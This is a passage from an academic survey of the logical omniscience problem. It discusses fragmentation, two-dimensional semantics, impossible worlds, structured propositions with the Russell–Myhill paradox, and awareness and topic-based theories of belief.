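The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at a glance. In the model, the worlds he leaves open include some where "and", "or" and "not" don't have their usual meanings, and the sentence is true at some of these. When he attends to particular sentences, he learns that the connectives behave normally when applied to them. He begins with "S" and "not W", and learns that "S and not W" is true exactly when both of those are. Then he attends to the whole first bracket, and learns that it is true exactly when "S" is. Continuing in this way, he learns that the last bracket is true exactly when "W" is, and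 that the part between the two brackets rules out "S" and "W" both being true. He now gives the sentence a probability of zero and declines the bet.

So the combined theory can handle some hard inferences from one premise, because understanding one complicated sentence takes many pieces of information about words. Elga and Rayo treat Gottlob Frege's case similarly. Frege understood his own system of logic but did not notice that one of its basic laws led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell pointed out the relevant instance in a letter.

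Bjerring and Tang argue that agents are still too omniscient within each fragment. Suppose that in one fragment Watson knows the general rule that if any two sentences are true, so is their conjunction. The rule then holds for all sentences at every world in that fragment. If he also knows there that "S" and "W" are true, then "S and W" is true at all those worlds, as is "W and (S and W)", and so on. With two premises and the rules for "not" and "if", he would know extremely complex theorems without working them out. Likewise, if Watson has the general rules for the three connectives in mind when he first looks at Moriarty's sentence, it is true at no world in that fragment, and he should see through the bet at once.

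One could reply that the premises and the rules are never in the same fragment. But then a person might accept that Rome is hot, and that Rome has many fountains if it is hot, and still have no tendency to conclude that Rome has many fountains. Elga and Rayo introduced their theory partly to avoid this. Another reply is that people know only particular instances of the rules, but first-year logic students learn them in general form. One could also say that "W and (S and W)" isn't yet salient to Watson, meaning he isn't attending to it. Elga and Rayo do allow someone to attend to a complex sentence without attending to its parts, as one can attend to a forest without attending to each tree. But Watson is already attending to all the parts and to the rule that combines them, and Bjerring and Tang see no reason why such a small increase in complexity should make the result inaccessible to him.

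Soysal, who defends Stalnaker's view of mathematics, also rejects fragmentation as a general solution. Ola can write the axioms and rules on one sheet of paper, announce that she is looking for a proof, and fail to find it. It seems ad hoc to insist that her knowledge of the axioms must be split between different situations. Soysal instead adds a condition to knowledge. To know that a mathematical sentence is true, a person must have information that rules out the worlds where it isn't, and also an algorithm that reliably answers "true" within reasonable time and effort. Ola may have an algorithm for listing the axioms but not one for finding the proof.

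This is plausible about Ola, and it keeps propositions as sets of worlds. But Soysal has to give up Hintikka's clause and part of the account of belief that led Stalnaker to closure. Ola's lack of an algorithm explains her ignorance, and sets of worlds only describe the information she would need the algorithm to extract. Schwarz also thinks the difficulty lies in accessing information, and finds existing fragmentation models too crude. A typical chess player can combine two or three facts about the board but not seven or eight, and Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this.

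### Two-dimensional semantics

Two-dimensional semantics is a more systematic way to use possible worlds when one thing has two names. In *Assertion Revisited*, Stalnaker starts from the observation that facts affect the truth of an utterance in two ways. They determine what the speaker's words express and whether that is true. Two-dimensional semantics keeps track of both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, it makes finer distinctions than the standard theory with the same basic resources.

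Suppose Daniels tells O'Leary, who doesn't know this yet, that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Let i be the actual world, where Venus appears both in the evening and in the morning. Let j be a world that O'Leary can't rule out, where "Hesperus" names a heavenly body seen in the evening and "Phosphorus" names a different one seen in the morning. Each row of the matrix shows what the sentence expresses if someone utters it at one of these worlds, and each column shows whether what it expresses is true at one of them.

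| "Hesperus is Phosphorus" | True at i? | True at j? |
|---|---|---|
| As uttered at i | **yes** | yes |
| As uttered at j | no | **no** |

At i, both names refer to Venus. Since a name picks out the same thing at every world, the sentence as uttered at i is true at both worlds. At j, the names refer to different bodies, so the sentence as uttered there is false at both. The diagonal, in bold, captures what O'Leary learns from Daniels. It contains each world at which the sentence, as uttered at that world, is true, so it includes i and excludes j. Neither row captures what he learns, because the row for i rules out no worlds and the row for j rules out both. For "Hesperus is Hesperus", all four entries are "yes", so the diagonal includes both worlds. The two sentences express the same necessary proposition at the actual world but have different diagonals, and O'Leary can know one diagonal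 without knowing the other.

The same method works for indexicals, which are words such as "I", "here" and "this" whose reference depends on who is speaking, where and when. Pierre lives in London and believes that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and that the city around him is not. Jacques tells him, "But this city is London." The sentence expresses a necessary truth if it is uttered in London and a necessary falsehood if it is uttered anywhere else. Its matrix looks just like the one above, and Pierre again learns the diagonal. David Kaplan's theory explains why the proposition varies with where the sentence is uttered. On his theory, the meaning of a sentence with an indexical is a rule that determines, for each context, which proposition the sentence expresses. "I am flying to Canberra tomorrow" expresses different propositions depending on who says it and on what day. Names like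 "Hesperus" don't depend on context in this way, so Kaplan's theory alone does not distinguish "Hesperus" from "Phosphorus".

Philosophers disagree about how to extend the method to names. For Stalnaker, the rows represent what the words would have meant if the facts had been different. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson hold the actual meaning of the words fixed and ask what the words would pick out if a given world turned out to be actual. For example, "Hesperus" might pick out whatever bright object appears in a certain part of the evening sky. On their reading, a sentence's diagonal is true at every world if and only if one can know the sentence by reasoning alone.

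That principle prevents the Chalmers–Jackson version from separating two logical truths. Compare "Either it is raining or it is not" with the valid formula of twenty letters from the previous section. Given the usual meanings of the connectives, each is true no matter which world turns out to be actual, and each has this matrix:

| Either logical truth | True at i? | True at j? |
|---|---|---|
| If i is actual | **yes** | yes |
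| If j is actual | yes | **yes** |

Every entry is "yes", so the two diagonals are the same, and anyone who knows one of these truths knows the other. Stalnaker's version can separate them, but only by letting the meanings of the words vary. He imagines someone who is unsure whether a written "7 + 5 = 12" is in ordinary notation or base eight. In base eight, "12" stands for ten, so the sentence is false and its diagonal is contingent. This is the metalinguistic account again, and it has the same trouble with a mathematician who has no doubts about the notation.

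The Chalmers–Jackson version also faces an objection even in the cases it explains. Suppose that the astronomer Leverrier uses "Neptune" for whatever planet disturbs the orbit of Uranus, while his wife uses it for whatever her husband is looking for. Then Leverrier can know by reasoning alone that Neptune, if it exists, disturbs the orbit of Uranus, and his wife can't. Chalmers and Jackson accept this. Stalnaker objects that meanings would then vary from person to person, and from day to day as a person's beliefs change.

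Berto points out that we abandon the view that contents are just sets of worlds if we separate logical or mathematical truths by the intensions of their parts. This approach could distinguish "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" from "2 + 2 = 4" because "equiangular" occurs only in the first. Two contents that are true at the same worlds would then differ because they have different constituents.

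### Which cases each strategy explains

The table shows how well each strategy, used alone, handles the three reasons for missing an equivalent. The last column is for the Chalmers–Jackson version of two-dimensional semantics.

| Reason | Ignorance of what a sentence expresses | Fragments | Two-dimensional semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning is too hard | only if what the sentence expresses does not follow from what the person knows | only if the person holds the premises apart | no |
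| One thing has two names | yes | no | yes |
| The person lacks a concept | doubtful | no | no |

Fragments alone can't separate the two names of Venus, because "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true at every world in every fragment. Combining fragments with the metalinguistic account explains more about hard reasoning than fragments do alone, as Watson's bet shows, but Bjerring and Tang's objection applies to the combination.

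None of the strategies easily explains the case of William III, who had no concept of nuclear war. Any fragment that contains the information that England can avoid war also contains the information that it can avoid nuclear war. Two-dimensional semantics gives the same result, since one can work out by reasoning alone that whoever avoids war avoids nuclear war. A defender of the metalinguistic account can at least add that William did not know what the sentence "England can avoid nuclear war" expresses. But somebody today who speaks only Portuguese doesn't know that either, and may still have the concept and worry about nuclear war.

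## Impossible worlds and structured propositions

Possible worlds alone cannot distinguish two logical truths unless words change their meanings from world to world. One remedy is to add worlds where logic fails. Another is to build propositions out of parts, much as we build sentences out of words. Both remedies let us distinguish almost any two sentences, which causes new problems.

### Worlds where logic fails

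In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, first published in 1975, Hintikka (1989) agreed that it is "obviously mistaken" to assume people are logically omniscient. He proposed admitting impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been but which look possible to a person. Someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic may still wonder whether Goldbach's conjecture is false. If the conjecture follows from the axioms, there is no possible world where the axioms are true and the conjecture is false, but there can be an impossible one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cresswell had already used such worlds in a logic of belief in 1970, though writers often credit Veikko Rantala, who published his version in 1982.

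Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, use a model of this kind with the following parts:

- a set of possible worlds and a set of impossible worlds;
- for each world, the worlds accessible from it, which may be of either kind;
- for each possible world, a list of the simple sentences true there, from which the usual rules for "not" and "and" settle the rest;
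- for each impossible world, a list of all the sentences true there, simple or complex.

The list for an impossible world need not obey any rules. It can contain "A and B" without containing A, or contain both A and "not A". The clause for belief is Hintikka's, applied to more worlds:

BA is true at a possible world w if and only if A is true at every world accessible from w, possible or impossible.

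An argument is still valid if it preserves truth at all possible worlds, so adding impossible worlds affects which beliefs the model attributes to people but not which sentences are equivalent.

Let p be "It is raining". Its double negation, "not not p", is logically equivalent to it. Here is a model in which Anna believes p and does not believe "not not p":

| World | Kind | Is p true? | Is "not not p" true? | Accessible from w1? |
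|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | possible | yes | yes | yes |
| w2 | possible | no | no | no |
| i | impossible, with only p on its list | yes | no | yes |

At w1, Anna believes p because p is true at both w1 and i. She doesn't believe "not not p", because it is missing from the list for i. If i were not accessible, she would believe both. If the only accessible world had just p and "not p" on its list, she would believe those two and nothing else, so her beliefs would be inconsistent without her believing everything.

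For any two different sentences, some impossible world has one on its list and not the other. We can therefore use the model to describe the mathematician who doubts Fermat's Last Theorem, the observer who doubts that Hesperus is Phosphorus, and William III. But in each case we just add a world with the right list, which doesn't explain why that world is accessible to that person. Bjerring objected in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (2013) that if anything goes at impossible worlds, the content of a sentence is no more informative than the sentence itself.

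One could instead require the lists to obey a weaker logic, such as a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. But people would then know everything that follows in the weaker logic from what they know, which is hardly more realistic. Bjerring and Skipper also point out that a computer program searching for proofs in classical logic might run out of memory. It would miss most consequences despite reasoning classically, so a weaker logic would be the wrong description of its reasoning.

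### Why easy inferences add up

Someone who can't settle Goldbach's conjecture can still tell that "It is raining" follows from "It is raining and windy". A good model should allow ignorance of remote consequences without implying that people miss obvious ones. In a letter to the philosopher Graham Priest, David Lewis wrote that he found himself reasoning about "subtly impossible situations" and rejecting blatantly impossible ones, but did not understand the distinction. Bjerring proved that no such distinction can be drawn if worlds are complete.

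Bjerring calls a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent if at most one application of a basic rule of inference gets from it to a sentence and its negation. Other inconsistent sets are subtly inconsistent. Compare these two:

- A; if A then B; not B.
- A; B; if A, then if B then C; not C.

The three-sentence set is blatantly inconsistent because B follows in one step, while the four-sentence set is subtly inconsistent because C follows in two.

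The four sentences cannot all be true at a complete world that is only subtly impossible, because a complete world contains either "if B then C" or its negation. If it contains "if B then C", that sentence conflicts blatantly with B and "not C". If it contains the negation, the negation conflicts blatantly with A and "if A, then if B then C".

This always happens. Take a language with only "not" and "if", which suffice to define the other connectives. A list of sentences is consistent if it meets two conditions:

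- It contains "not A" exactly when it does not contain A.
- It contains "if A then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B.

If a list meets the conditions for "not" and "if", we can make everything on it true by counting a simple sentence as true exactly when it is on the list. So an inconsistent list must break one of the conditions. If a complete list breaks the condition for "not", it contains some sentence and its negation. If it breaks the condition for "if", it contains either "if A then B" together with A and "not B", or "not (if A then B)" together with "not A" or with B. These combinations are all blatantly inconsistent, given the rule that "not (if A then B)" yields both A and "not B" in one step. Other standard systems may need a few steps.

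Every complete impossible world is therefore blatantly impossible. If a person can rule out all blatantly impossible worlds, only possible worlds remain, and the person is logically omniscient. If some impossible worlds remain, the person may miss even the easiest consequences.

Bjerring's theorem leaves room for partial worlds, which do not settle every question. A partial world can contain the four sentences and neither "if B then C" nor its negation. But if such a world is accessible to Anna, she fails to believe "if B then C", even if she believes A and "if A, then if B then C". We could rule this out by requiring every world to contain whatever follows from its list in one easy step. Bjerring and Skipper show that this requirement is too strong:

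1. Suppose that a long proof leads from some premises to a conclusion, and each step is easy.
2. A world that contains the premises must contain the first line that follows from them.
3. It then contains everything needed for the next line, so it must contain that line too.
4. Continuing in this way, it must contain the conclusion.

If the easy rules form a complete system of logic, a world closed under all of them contains every logical consequence of what it contains. Likewise, people who believed every easy consequence of their beliefs would believe every consequence. Nobody believes every consequence of their beliefs, so everyone must miss some easy ones.

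### Jago's reply

Mark Jago accepts this conclusion and calls the missed consequences epistemic oversights. He wants to explain why it seems wrong to accuse a sensible person of any particular one. In *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, Jago (2013) compares the problem to the sorites paradox. Taking three sweets at a party is not greedy and taking a thousand is, but we could never say exactly which number is the smallest greedy one. Similarly, a person may clearly know the premises of a long proof and clearly not know its conclusion. The person's knowledge must end at some step, but Jago holds that it is never determinate that it ends at a given step. We should assert only what is determinate, so we can never rationally assert that someone has a particular oversight.

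Jago's worlds are partial. Each has a list of sentences that it represents as true and another of sentences that it represents as false, and a sentence may be on neither list. The rank of an inconsistent world is the size of the smallest proof that its lists conflict. If the same sentence is on both lists, the rank is 1. If "A and B" is on the "true" list and A is on the "false" list, the rank is at most 2. Consistent worlds rank above all inconsistent ones. People can treat a world as possible if its rank is high enough, but "high enough" has no sharp boundary, just as "tall" has none.

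For a given boundary, A is a trivial consequence of some premises if every world that represents the premises as true and A as false falls below the boundary. Inferring B from A and "if A then B" needs a boundary of at least 3 to count as trivial, and inferring "not A or not B" from "not (A and B)" needs one of at least 7.

To represent indeterminacy, the model assigns each person several alternative sets of accessible worlds. A person determinately knows something if they know it on every alternative. Suppose Anna determinately knows some premises, and A is a trivial consequence of them. No world accessible to her represents A as false, because such a world would fall below the boundary. Some accessible impossible worlds may leave A open, but one of the alternatives drops those worlds, and on that alternative Anna knows A. So it is not determinate that she fails to know it.

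Bjerring and Skipper think some oversights are determinate. They imagine a simple program that believes p1, "if p1 then p2", "if p2 then p3" and so on, and nothing else. It can apply the rule for "if" only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p2, which it determinately does not believe. They add that the program can immediately answer "yes" if asked whether p2 is true, and that indeterminacy does not explain this.

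Jago might reply that the program does believe p2, since he counts readiness to say "yes" as a good, though fallible, test of implicit belief. For example, someone who makes plans for next week believes that aliens will not abduct them before then, even if they have never thought about it. But the same problem then arises for p3. By this test, the program does not believe p3, because reaching p3 from its stored beliefs takes two steps. Yet p3 follows in one step from p2 and "if p2 then p3", both of which the program now counts as believing. Jago's view is more plausible for people, whose limits are less sharp than the program's.

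### Counting the steps

Bjerring and Skipper's own solution is to distinguish what people believe from what they can easily work out. The formula ⟨n⟩BA means that the person believes A after some chain of at most n steps of reasoning. It is true if and only if we can make A true at every accessible world by adding, to the list for each accessible impossible world, sentences that follow from that list in at most n steps. Possible worlds need no additions, because they already contain all the consequences of what is true there.

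Suppose the only impossible world accessible to Anna has "It is raining" and "If it is raining, the match is off" on its list, and both are true at every accessible possible world. She believes both sentences but not "The match is off", because it is missing from the list. Applying the rule for "if" once adds it to the list. So ⟨1⟩B(the match is off) is true, and if someone asks her about the match, she can make the inference and answer.

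Bjerring and Skipper prove that step counts add up along a chain of reasoning. If Anna can reach p in one step and "if p then q" in two, she can reach q with one more step, for a total of four. In general, if q follows in n steps from several premises, she can reach q in n steps plus the total for reaching the premises. Easy steps therefore no longer lead to omniscience, because a long proof may take more steps than she can manage. The number of steps that counts as easy can differ between, say, an experienced logician and a first-year student. If there were no limit and the rules were complete for propositional logic, people could work out exactly those consequences that standard logics of belief say they already believe.

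This seems the right way to treat Fermat's Last Theorem, where people fail to reach the conclusion because it is many steps from the premises. The drawback is that Anna can count as logically competent and believe "It is raining and windy" without yet believing "It is raining". Anyone who agrees with Williamson that knowing a conjunction may already constitute knowing its parts will object to the corresponding claim about knowledge.

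The account also does less well when somebody lacks a concept. Suppose the rules allow a step from A to "A or B", as most systems do. William III believed that England could avoid war, so he would be one step away from believing that England could avoid war or could avoid nuclear war, even though he lacked the concept of nuclear war. Bjerring and Skipper leave the choice of rules open, so we could restrict this rule to sentences the person can understand, but we would then need a separate account of which sentences those are.

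### Propositions with parts

A different approach treats propositions as structured, rather than as sets of worlds of any kind. A structured proposition has parts whose order mirrors the sentence expressing it. Cresswell was a pioneer of this approach in the 1970s, and Scott Soames and Jeffrey King later defended versions of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, "Robin loves Batman" expresses the ordered triple ⟨Robin, loving, Batman⟩, while "Batman loves Robin" expresses ⟨Batman, loving, Robin⟩, which has the same parts in a different order.

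To see how this applies to logical equivalents, let P and Q be the propositions that p and q express. Let NOT be the operation that switches truth and falsity, and let AND and OR be the operations for "and" and "or".

| Sentence | Structured proposition |
|---|---|
| p | P |
| not not p | ⟨NOT, ⟨NOT, P⟩⟩ |
| p and (q or not q) | ⟨AND, P, ⟨OR, Q, ⟨NOT, Q⟩⟩⟩ |
| p and q | ⟨AND, P, Q⟩ |
| q and p | ⟨AND, Q, P⟩ |

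The sentences in the top three rows are logically equivalent, as are those in the bottom two. But all five structures are different, and so are the propositions. Belief can then be a relation to structures, and Anna can believe P without believing ⟨NOT, ⟨NOT, P⟩⟩. The structures don't determine whether she does, or whether believing ⟨AND, P, Q⟩ involves believing P, so we still need a theory of belief.

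How finely the theory distinguishes propositions also depends on how small their parts are. If "This is an equilateral triangle" expressed a proposition with only two parts, an object and a property, and properties were just sets of possible instances, "This is an equiangular triangle" would express the same proposition. The theory can distinguish the two by treating sides and angles as further parts. It also offers a natural treatment of the case of William III. The proposition that England can avoid nuclear war has a part that corresponds to "nuclear", and we could say that nobody can believe the proposition without a concept of that part.

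Names are harder to handle because, on the versions of the theory defended by Soames and Nathan Salmon, a name contributes only the person or thing it names. "Mark Twain is Mark Twain" and "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens" then express the same structured proposition, since each consists of the man, identity and the man again. Soames replies that the reader who lives next door to Mr Clemens already believes this proposition but assents to only one of the sentences. Salmon says that people believe propositions under "guises", and that the reader believes this one under one guise but not another.

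The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example of Jago's that is harder to treat in either way. Suppose people at a 1972 concert wonder whether Ziggy Stardust is David Bowie. "If Bowie isn't Bowie, then Bowie isn't Bowie" is trivially true, while "If Ziggy isn't Bowie, then Bowie isn't Bowie" seems false. Since Ziggy is Bowie, on this theory both sentences have the same structure. Neither is about what anyone believes, so it is unclear why guises should matter. A defender could say that "if" is partly about what the speaker knows.

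One could also follow Frege and build propositions from ways of thinking about things instead of the things themselves. But if a way of thinking is only a function that picks out a thing at each possible world, "Ziggy" and "Bowie" still contribute the same function. Adding impossible worlds where Ziggy isn't Bowie would separate them, but the distinction would then come from those worlds rather than from the structure. Pavel Tichý's Transparent Intensional Logic instead treats meanings as procedures, and different procedures can pick out the same thing.

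### The Russell–Myhill contradiction

A more serious problem is that the simplest theory of structured propositions is inconsistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell-Myhill Paradox*, Russell discovered the inconsistency in 1902 and discussed it the following year in an appendix to *The Principles of Mathematics*. John Myhill rediscovered it in 1958 while studying a logic developed by Alonzo Church.

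The argument is about propositions that generalise over classes of propositions. If m is a class of propositions, let T(m) be the proposition that every member of m is true. Sometimes T(m) belongs to m. For example, if m contained all propositions, it would contain T(m). Usually T(m) does not belong to m. If the only member of m is the proposition that snow is white, T(m) is a different proposition with m as one of its parts. The contradiction comes from collecting all the propositions of the usual kind:

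1. For every class m of propositions, there is a proposition T(m).
2. Different structures give different propositions. Since T(m) has m as a part, T(m) and T(n) are the same proposition only if m and n are the same class.
3. Let w be the class of every proposition that is T(m) for some class m to which it does not belong.
4. By step 1, there is a proposition T(w). Call it r.
5. Suppose that r belongs to w. By step 3, r is then T(m) for some class m to which r does not belong.
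6. Since r is both T(m) and T(w), m is the same class as w, by step 2. So r does not belong to w, which contradicts the supposition in step 5.
7. Therefore r does not belong to w.
8. But r is T(w), so it is T(m) for a class to which it does not belong, namely w itself. By step 3, r belongs to w, which contradicts step 7.

We can also see the problem by counting. Georg Cantor proved that any collection has more subclasses than members, so there should be more classes of propositions than propositions. But steps 1 and 2 give each class a different proposition, which requires at least as many propositions as classes.

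Intensionalists can reject step 2. Suppose one class contains only the proposition that 2 + 2 = 4, and another contains only the proposition that grass is green or not green. On a structured view, these are different classes, and T gives a different proposition for each. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, T gives the set of all worlds in both cases.

A defender of structure could give up step 2 only for propositions about classes of propositions. This would not affect the examples about triangles and double negation, but the defender should ideally explain why structure matters in those examples and not for T(m).

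The other main responses keep step 2 and restrict which propositions or classes there are. In Russell's theory, propositions come in orders, and a proposition that generalises over propositions of one order belongs to a higher order. The class w can then contain only propositions up to some order, and r belongs to a higher one, so step 8 fails. The drawback is that no proposition can be about all propositions. Russell also added axioms of reducibility so that he could still derive ordinary mathematics, but these axioms bring back a version of the contradiction.

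Another response follows the standard treatment of sets. It takes classes and propositions to form in stages, so that a class comes after its members and T(m) comes after m. T(m) therefore never belongs to m, and w would have to contain T(m) for every m. Since new ones appear at every stage, w cannot form at any stage, which blocks step 3.

In *Russell-Myhill and Grounding*, Kment argues that natural assumptions about grounding give defenders of structured propositions an independent reason to reject the assumptions about what exists that lead to several versions of the paradox. One fact grounds another if the second holds in virtue of the first. The argument has yet to be extended to all versions. Others restrict which properties and relations one can build, which blocks the paradox without sorting propositions into orders.

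All of these responses give up something that seemed obvious. But so did the response to Russell's similar paradox about classes, and few people concluded from it that there are no classes. The contradiction refutes only the combination of fine structure with unrestricted assumptions about what exists, so propositions may still have parts.

### "p and q" and "q and p"

Both theories, in the forms given here, distinguish "p and q" from "q and p". An impossible world's list can include one without the other, and ⟨AND, P, Q⟩ is a different ordered structure from ⟨AND, Q, P⟩.

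This seems too fine for a theory of what sentences say. "It's windy and rainy today" and "It's rainy and windy today" seem to say the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that one reason for talking about propositions is that different sentences can say the same thing, and we lose that reason if every sentence has its own proposition. It is also hard to imagine someone who understands "and", considers both sentences, and believes only one. The distinction is more useful in a record of which sentences a person has accepted so far, where listing them separately does no harm.

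Either theory can remove the distinction. We can require that any impossible world with "p and q" on its list also has "q and p". This doesn't bring back omniscience, because repeatedly swapping the parts of a conjunction only rearranges the same sentence, whereas the argument about chains of easy inferences needs rules that together reach every logical consequence. In a structured proposition, AND can apply to the unordered set {P, Q} instead of to P and Q in order. This identifies "p and p" with "q and q" whenever P and Q are the same proposition, but it still separates "p and p" from p. It also doesn't avoid the Russell–Myhill contradiction, since T(m) still has m as a part.

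## Awareness, topics and truthmakers

William III had no concept of nuclear war, so no amount of reasoning could have led him to believe that England could avoid one. The theories in the previous section can describe his case, but only with an impossible world chosen for the purpose or an extra rule about which concepts a believer needs. Other theories start from limits like his. They keep possible worlds and add a second condition on belief, concerning what a person can think about.

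### Lists of sentences

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published one such theory, awareness logic, in 1988. It keeps Hintikka's clause but treats it as a definition of implicit belief. For explicit belief, each person also has a list, at each world, of the sentences they are aware of there. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, give the clause for knowledge. For belief it becomes:

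A person explicitly believes A at w if and only if A is true at every world accessible from w and is on the person's list at w.

Suppose Zoe can hear a hen in her yard but has never heard of dogs. Sentences about dogs are therefore missing from her list. She explicitly believes "There is a hen", but only implicitly believes "There is a hen, and there is either a dog or no dog".

An awareness list can contain any sentences, so it can separate any two. It can include "Jones is horrendously late" and leave out "Jones is late". Hawke and colleagues think nobody could know the first without knowing the second, however distracted they were, because the second is part of the first's content. Requiring lists to include such parts would exclude this case, but it faces an objection that Hawke and colleagues raise against theories that represent knowledge by a set of sentences. They object that any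 restriction on the set either looks ad hoc or gives up the idea that the contents of knowledge are as fine-grained as language.

It is also unclear what it means for a sentence to be on a person's list. If it means that the person understands the sentence, Fermat's Last Theorem was on the list of every mathematician who wondered about it. Since the theorem is true at every world, they would all have explicitly believed it. If it means that the person has worked out that the sentence is true, the theorem can be missing from their lists, but then the list records their ignorance without explaining it.

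Some versions let the list grow. If Zoe explicitly knows A and "if A then B", then B is true at all her accessible worlds, and realising that B just adds it to her list. This suggests that implicit knowledge is what a person could come to know by thinking. Hawke and colleagues give a counterexample. Beth knows Theorem 1 from her tutor. She also believes Theorem 2, which is false, because her usually reliable professor told her it was true. She then proves that the theorems are inconsistent, so it follows from what she knows that Theorem 2 is false. But when she puts this together, she reasonably starts to doubt her tutor, loses her knowledge of Theorem 1, and never comes to know that Theorem 2 is false.

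A stricter version of awareness logic makes the lists less arbitrary. A sentence is atomic if it doesn't contain "not", "and", "or" or similar operators. In the stricter version, a person is aware of a sentence if and only if they are aware of every atomic sentence in it. Anyone aware of p is then also aware of "not not p", and anyone aware of a conjunction is aware of its parts. But awareness still depends on sentences. Someone who speaks no Dutch is presumably not aware of the Dutch sentence for "It is raining", although they could believe what it says.

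### Worlds paired with topics

Two-component semantics uses topics where awareness logic uses lists. *Topics of Thought* (Berto 2022) represents a proposition as the set of worlds where it is true paired with its topic. Two propositions can therefore be true at the same worlds but differ in topic.

Topics have parts and can overlap. Mathematics includes arithmetic, for example, and shares some of logic with philosophy. The theory represents this with a single operation called fusion, written ⊕, which combines two topics into one. It obeys three rules:

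- a ⊕ a = a
- a ⊕ b = b ⊕ a
- (a ⊕ b) ⊕ c = a ⊕ (b ⊕ c)

So repeating a topic adds nothing, and neither order nor grouping matters. A topic a is part of a topic b, written a ≤ b, if and only if a ⊕ b = b, which means that adding a to b changes nothing because b already includes it.

A model assigns a topic to each atomic sentence. Writing t(A) for the topic of A, we can work out the topics of longer sentences as follows:

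- t(not A) = t(A)
- t(A and B) = t(A) ⊕ t(B)
- t(A or B) = t(A) ⊕ t(B)

The words "not", "and" and "or" therefore add no topic of their own. Berto argues for this by asking what would count as changing the subject. It is hard to imagine a conversation where "Jane is a lawyer" is on topic and "Jane is not a lawyer" is off topic. In one apparent counterexample, a chief executive says that a meeting will cover only what people should do, and not what they needn't do. "Jane should phone the client" then seems on topic, while its negation, "Jane need not phone the client", seems off topic. But if somebody suggested that Jane should phone, a colleague could disagree by saying that she needn't, without changing the subject. Berto is less confident about "necessarily", since "Necessarily, John is human" often seems to raise a different issue from "John is human".

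The topic of an atomic sentence is more than the collection of things it mentions. "Man bites dog" and "Dog bites man" mention the same things, but Berto agrees with the philosopher Stephen Yablo that their topics differ.

As before, let g be the whole topic that a person grasps, where grasping a topic means having the concepts needed to think about it. The clause for belief is:

BA is true at w if and only if A is true at every world accessible from w, and t(A) ≤ g.

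The clause for knowledge has the same form, with its own accessibility relation. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* builds its logics of ignorance on models of this kind.

Zoe's yard has a hen and a dog at w1, and only a hen at w2, the actual world. Both worlds are accessible from w2. The three topics are hens, dogs, and their fusion, hens ⊕ dogs. The last two columns show what Zoe believes before and after she learns what a dog is.

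| Sentence | True at w1? | True at w2? | Topic | Believed if g = hens? | Believed if g = hens ⊕ dogs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a hen | yes | yes | hens | yes | yes |
| There is a hen, and there is either a dog or no dog | yes | yes | hens ⊕ dogs | no | yes |
| There is either a dog or no dog | yes | yes | dogs | no | yes |
| There is a dog | yes | no | dogs | no | no |

The first two sentences are logically equivalent. While g is just hens, Zoe believes the first but not the second, because hens ⊕ dogs is not part of hens. So belief is not closed under logical equivalence. After she learns the concept, she believes both, but she still doesn't believe that there is a dog, because that is false at w2.

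As in the logic of framing effects, people believe whatever follows from their beliefs, provided that they grasp its topic. This covers the step from a conjunction to its parts without any special rule about lists, but not the step from A to "A or B", because B can bring in a new topic. As Hawke and colleagues point out, William III might have known that France would go to war without knowing that France would either go to war or develop a nuclear arsenal. Bjerring and Skipper's step-by-step theory needed an account of which sentences are within a person's reach, and topics could provide one.

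Hawke and colleagues also argue that allowing new topics has absurd consequences for what our knowledge is about. "Jane is friendly" entails "Jane is not both unfriendly and an admirer of Plutarch". If knowing the first always included knowing the second, everyone who knew that Jane was friendly would know something partly about Plutarch.

### When a person grasps both topics

Belief is still closed under equivalence when a person grasps both topics. Equivalent sentences are true at the same accessible worlds, so someone who believes one can fail to believe the other only if they don't grasp its topic. The same goes for knowledge. The pupil who measured the sides of the triangle understands what angles are and so presumably grasps both topics, in which case the theory implies that the pupil already knows that the angles are equal.

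Suppose a teacher says that the triangle has three equal sides or three equal angles, without saying which. This disjunction is true at exactly the worlds where the triangle has three equal angles, and its topic includes the topic of "the triangle has three equal angles". So a pupil who learns the disjunction from the teacher thereby knows that the angles are equal, without measuring anything.

Hawke and colleagues discuss a similar result about Goldbach's conjecture. Suppose the conjecture is true and somebody knows that it is either true or false. Since "or" and "not" add no topic, this person grasps the topic of the conjecture. A true mathematical claim is true at every world, so it follows that the person knows the conjecture is true. Hawke and colleagues agree that this is implausible and consider several ways to avoid it.

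One is Stalnaker's idea that the ignorance is about what sentences express. They find this convincing for p with a thousand "not"s in front of it. Somebody who knows that roses are red but hesitates over the longer sentence is unsure what that sentence says, not whether roses are red. But they doubt that "Goldbach's conjecture is true" is just an unfamiliar way of expressing something easy to know.

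Another option is to admit some mathematically impossible worlds, where the conjecture is false. But suppose the conjecture follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and someone knows that the axioms hold and that the conjecture is either true or false. To model this person as not knowing the conjecture, we would need an accessible world where the axioms are true and one of their logical consequences is false. Once we admit such worlds, it is hard to avoid admitting the lawless lists of the previous section.

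Here Hawke and colleagues appeal to fragmentation. In their full theory, each of a person's frames of mind has its own set of worlds and its own topic. They suggest that "She knows A and B" can be true when she knows A in one frame and B in another. Someone could then know the axioms in one frame and think about the conjecture in another without combining the two. This doesn't help with the simpler case, because the conjecture is true at every world in every frame, including the one in which she thinks about it.

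One might also worry that the axioms already include the topic of every theorem, so that anyone who knows the axioms knows all of mathematics. Hawke and colleagues reply that a general claim need not include the topics of its instances. For example, Beth can believe that everyone in the Netherlands is cold without believing that Jane is, if she has no idea that Jane is there. But this only explains how people can be ignorant of theorems they have not yet thought about, and mathematicians usually think about theorems before they prove them.

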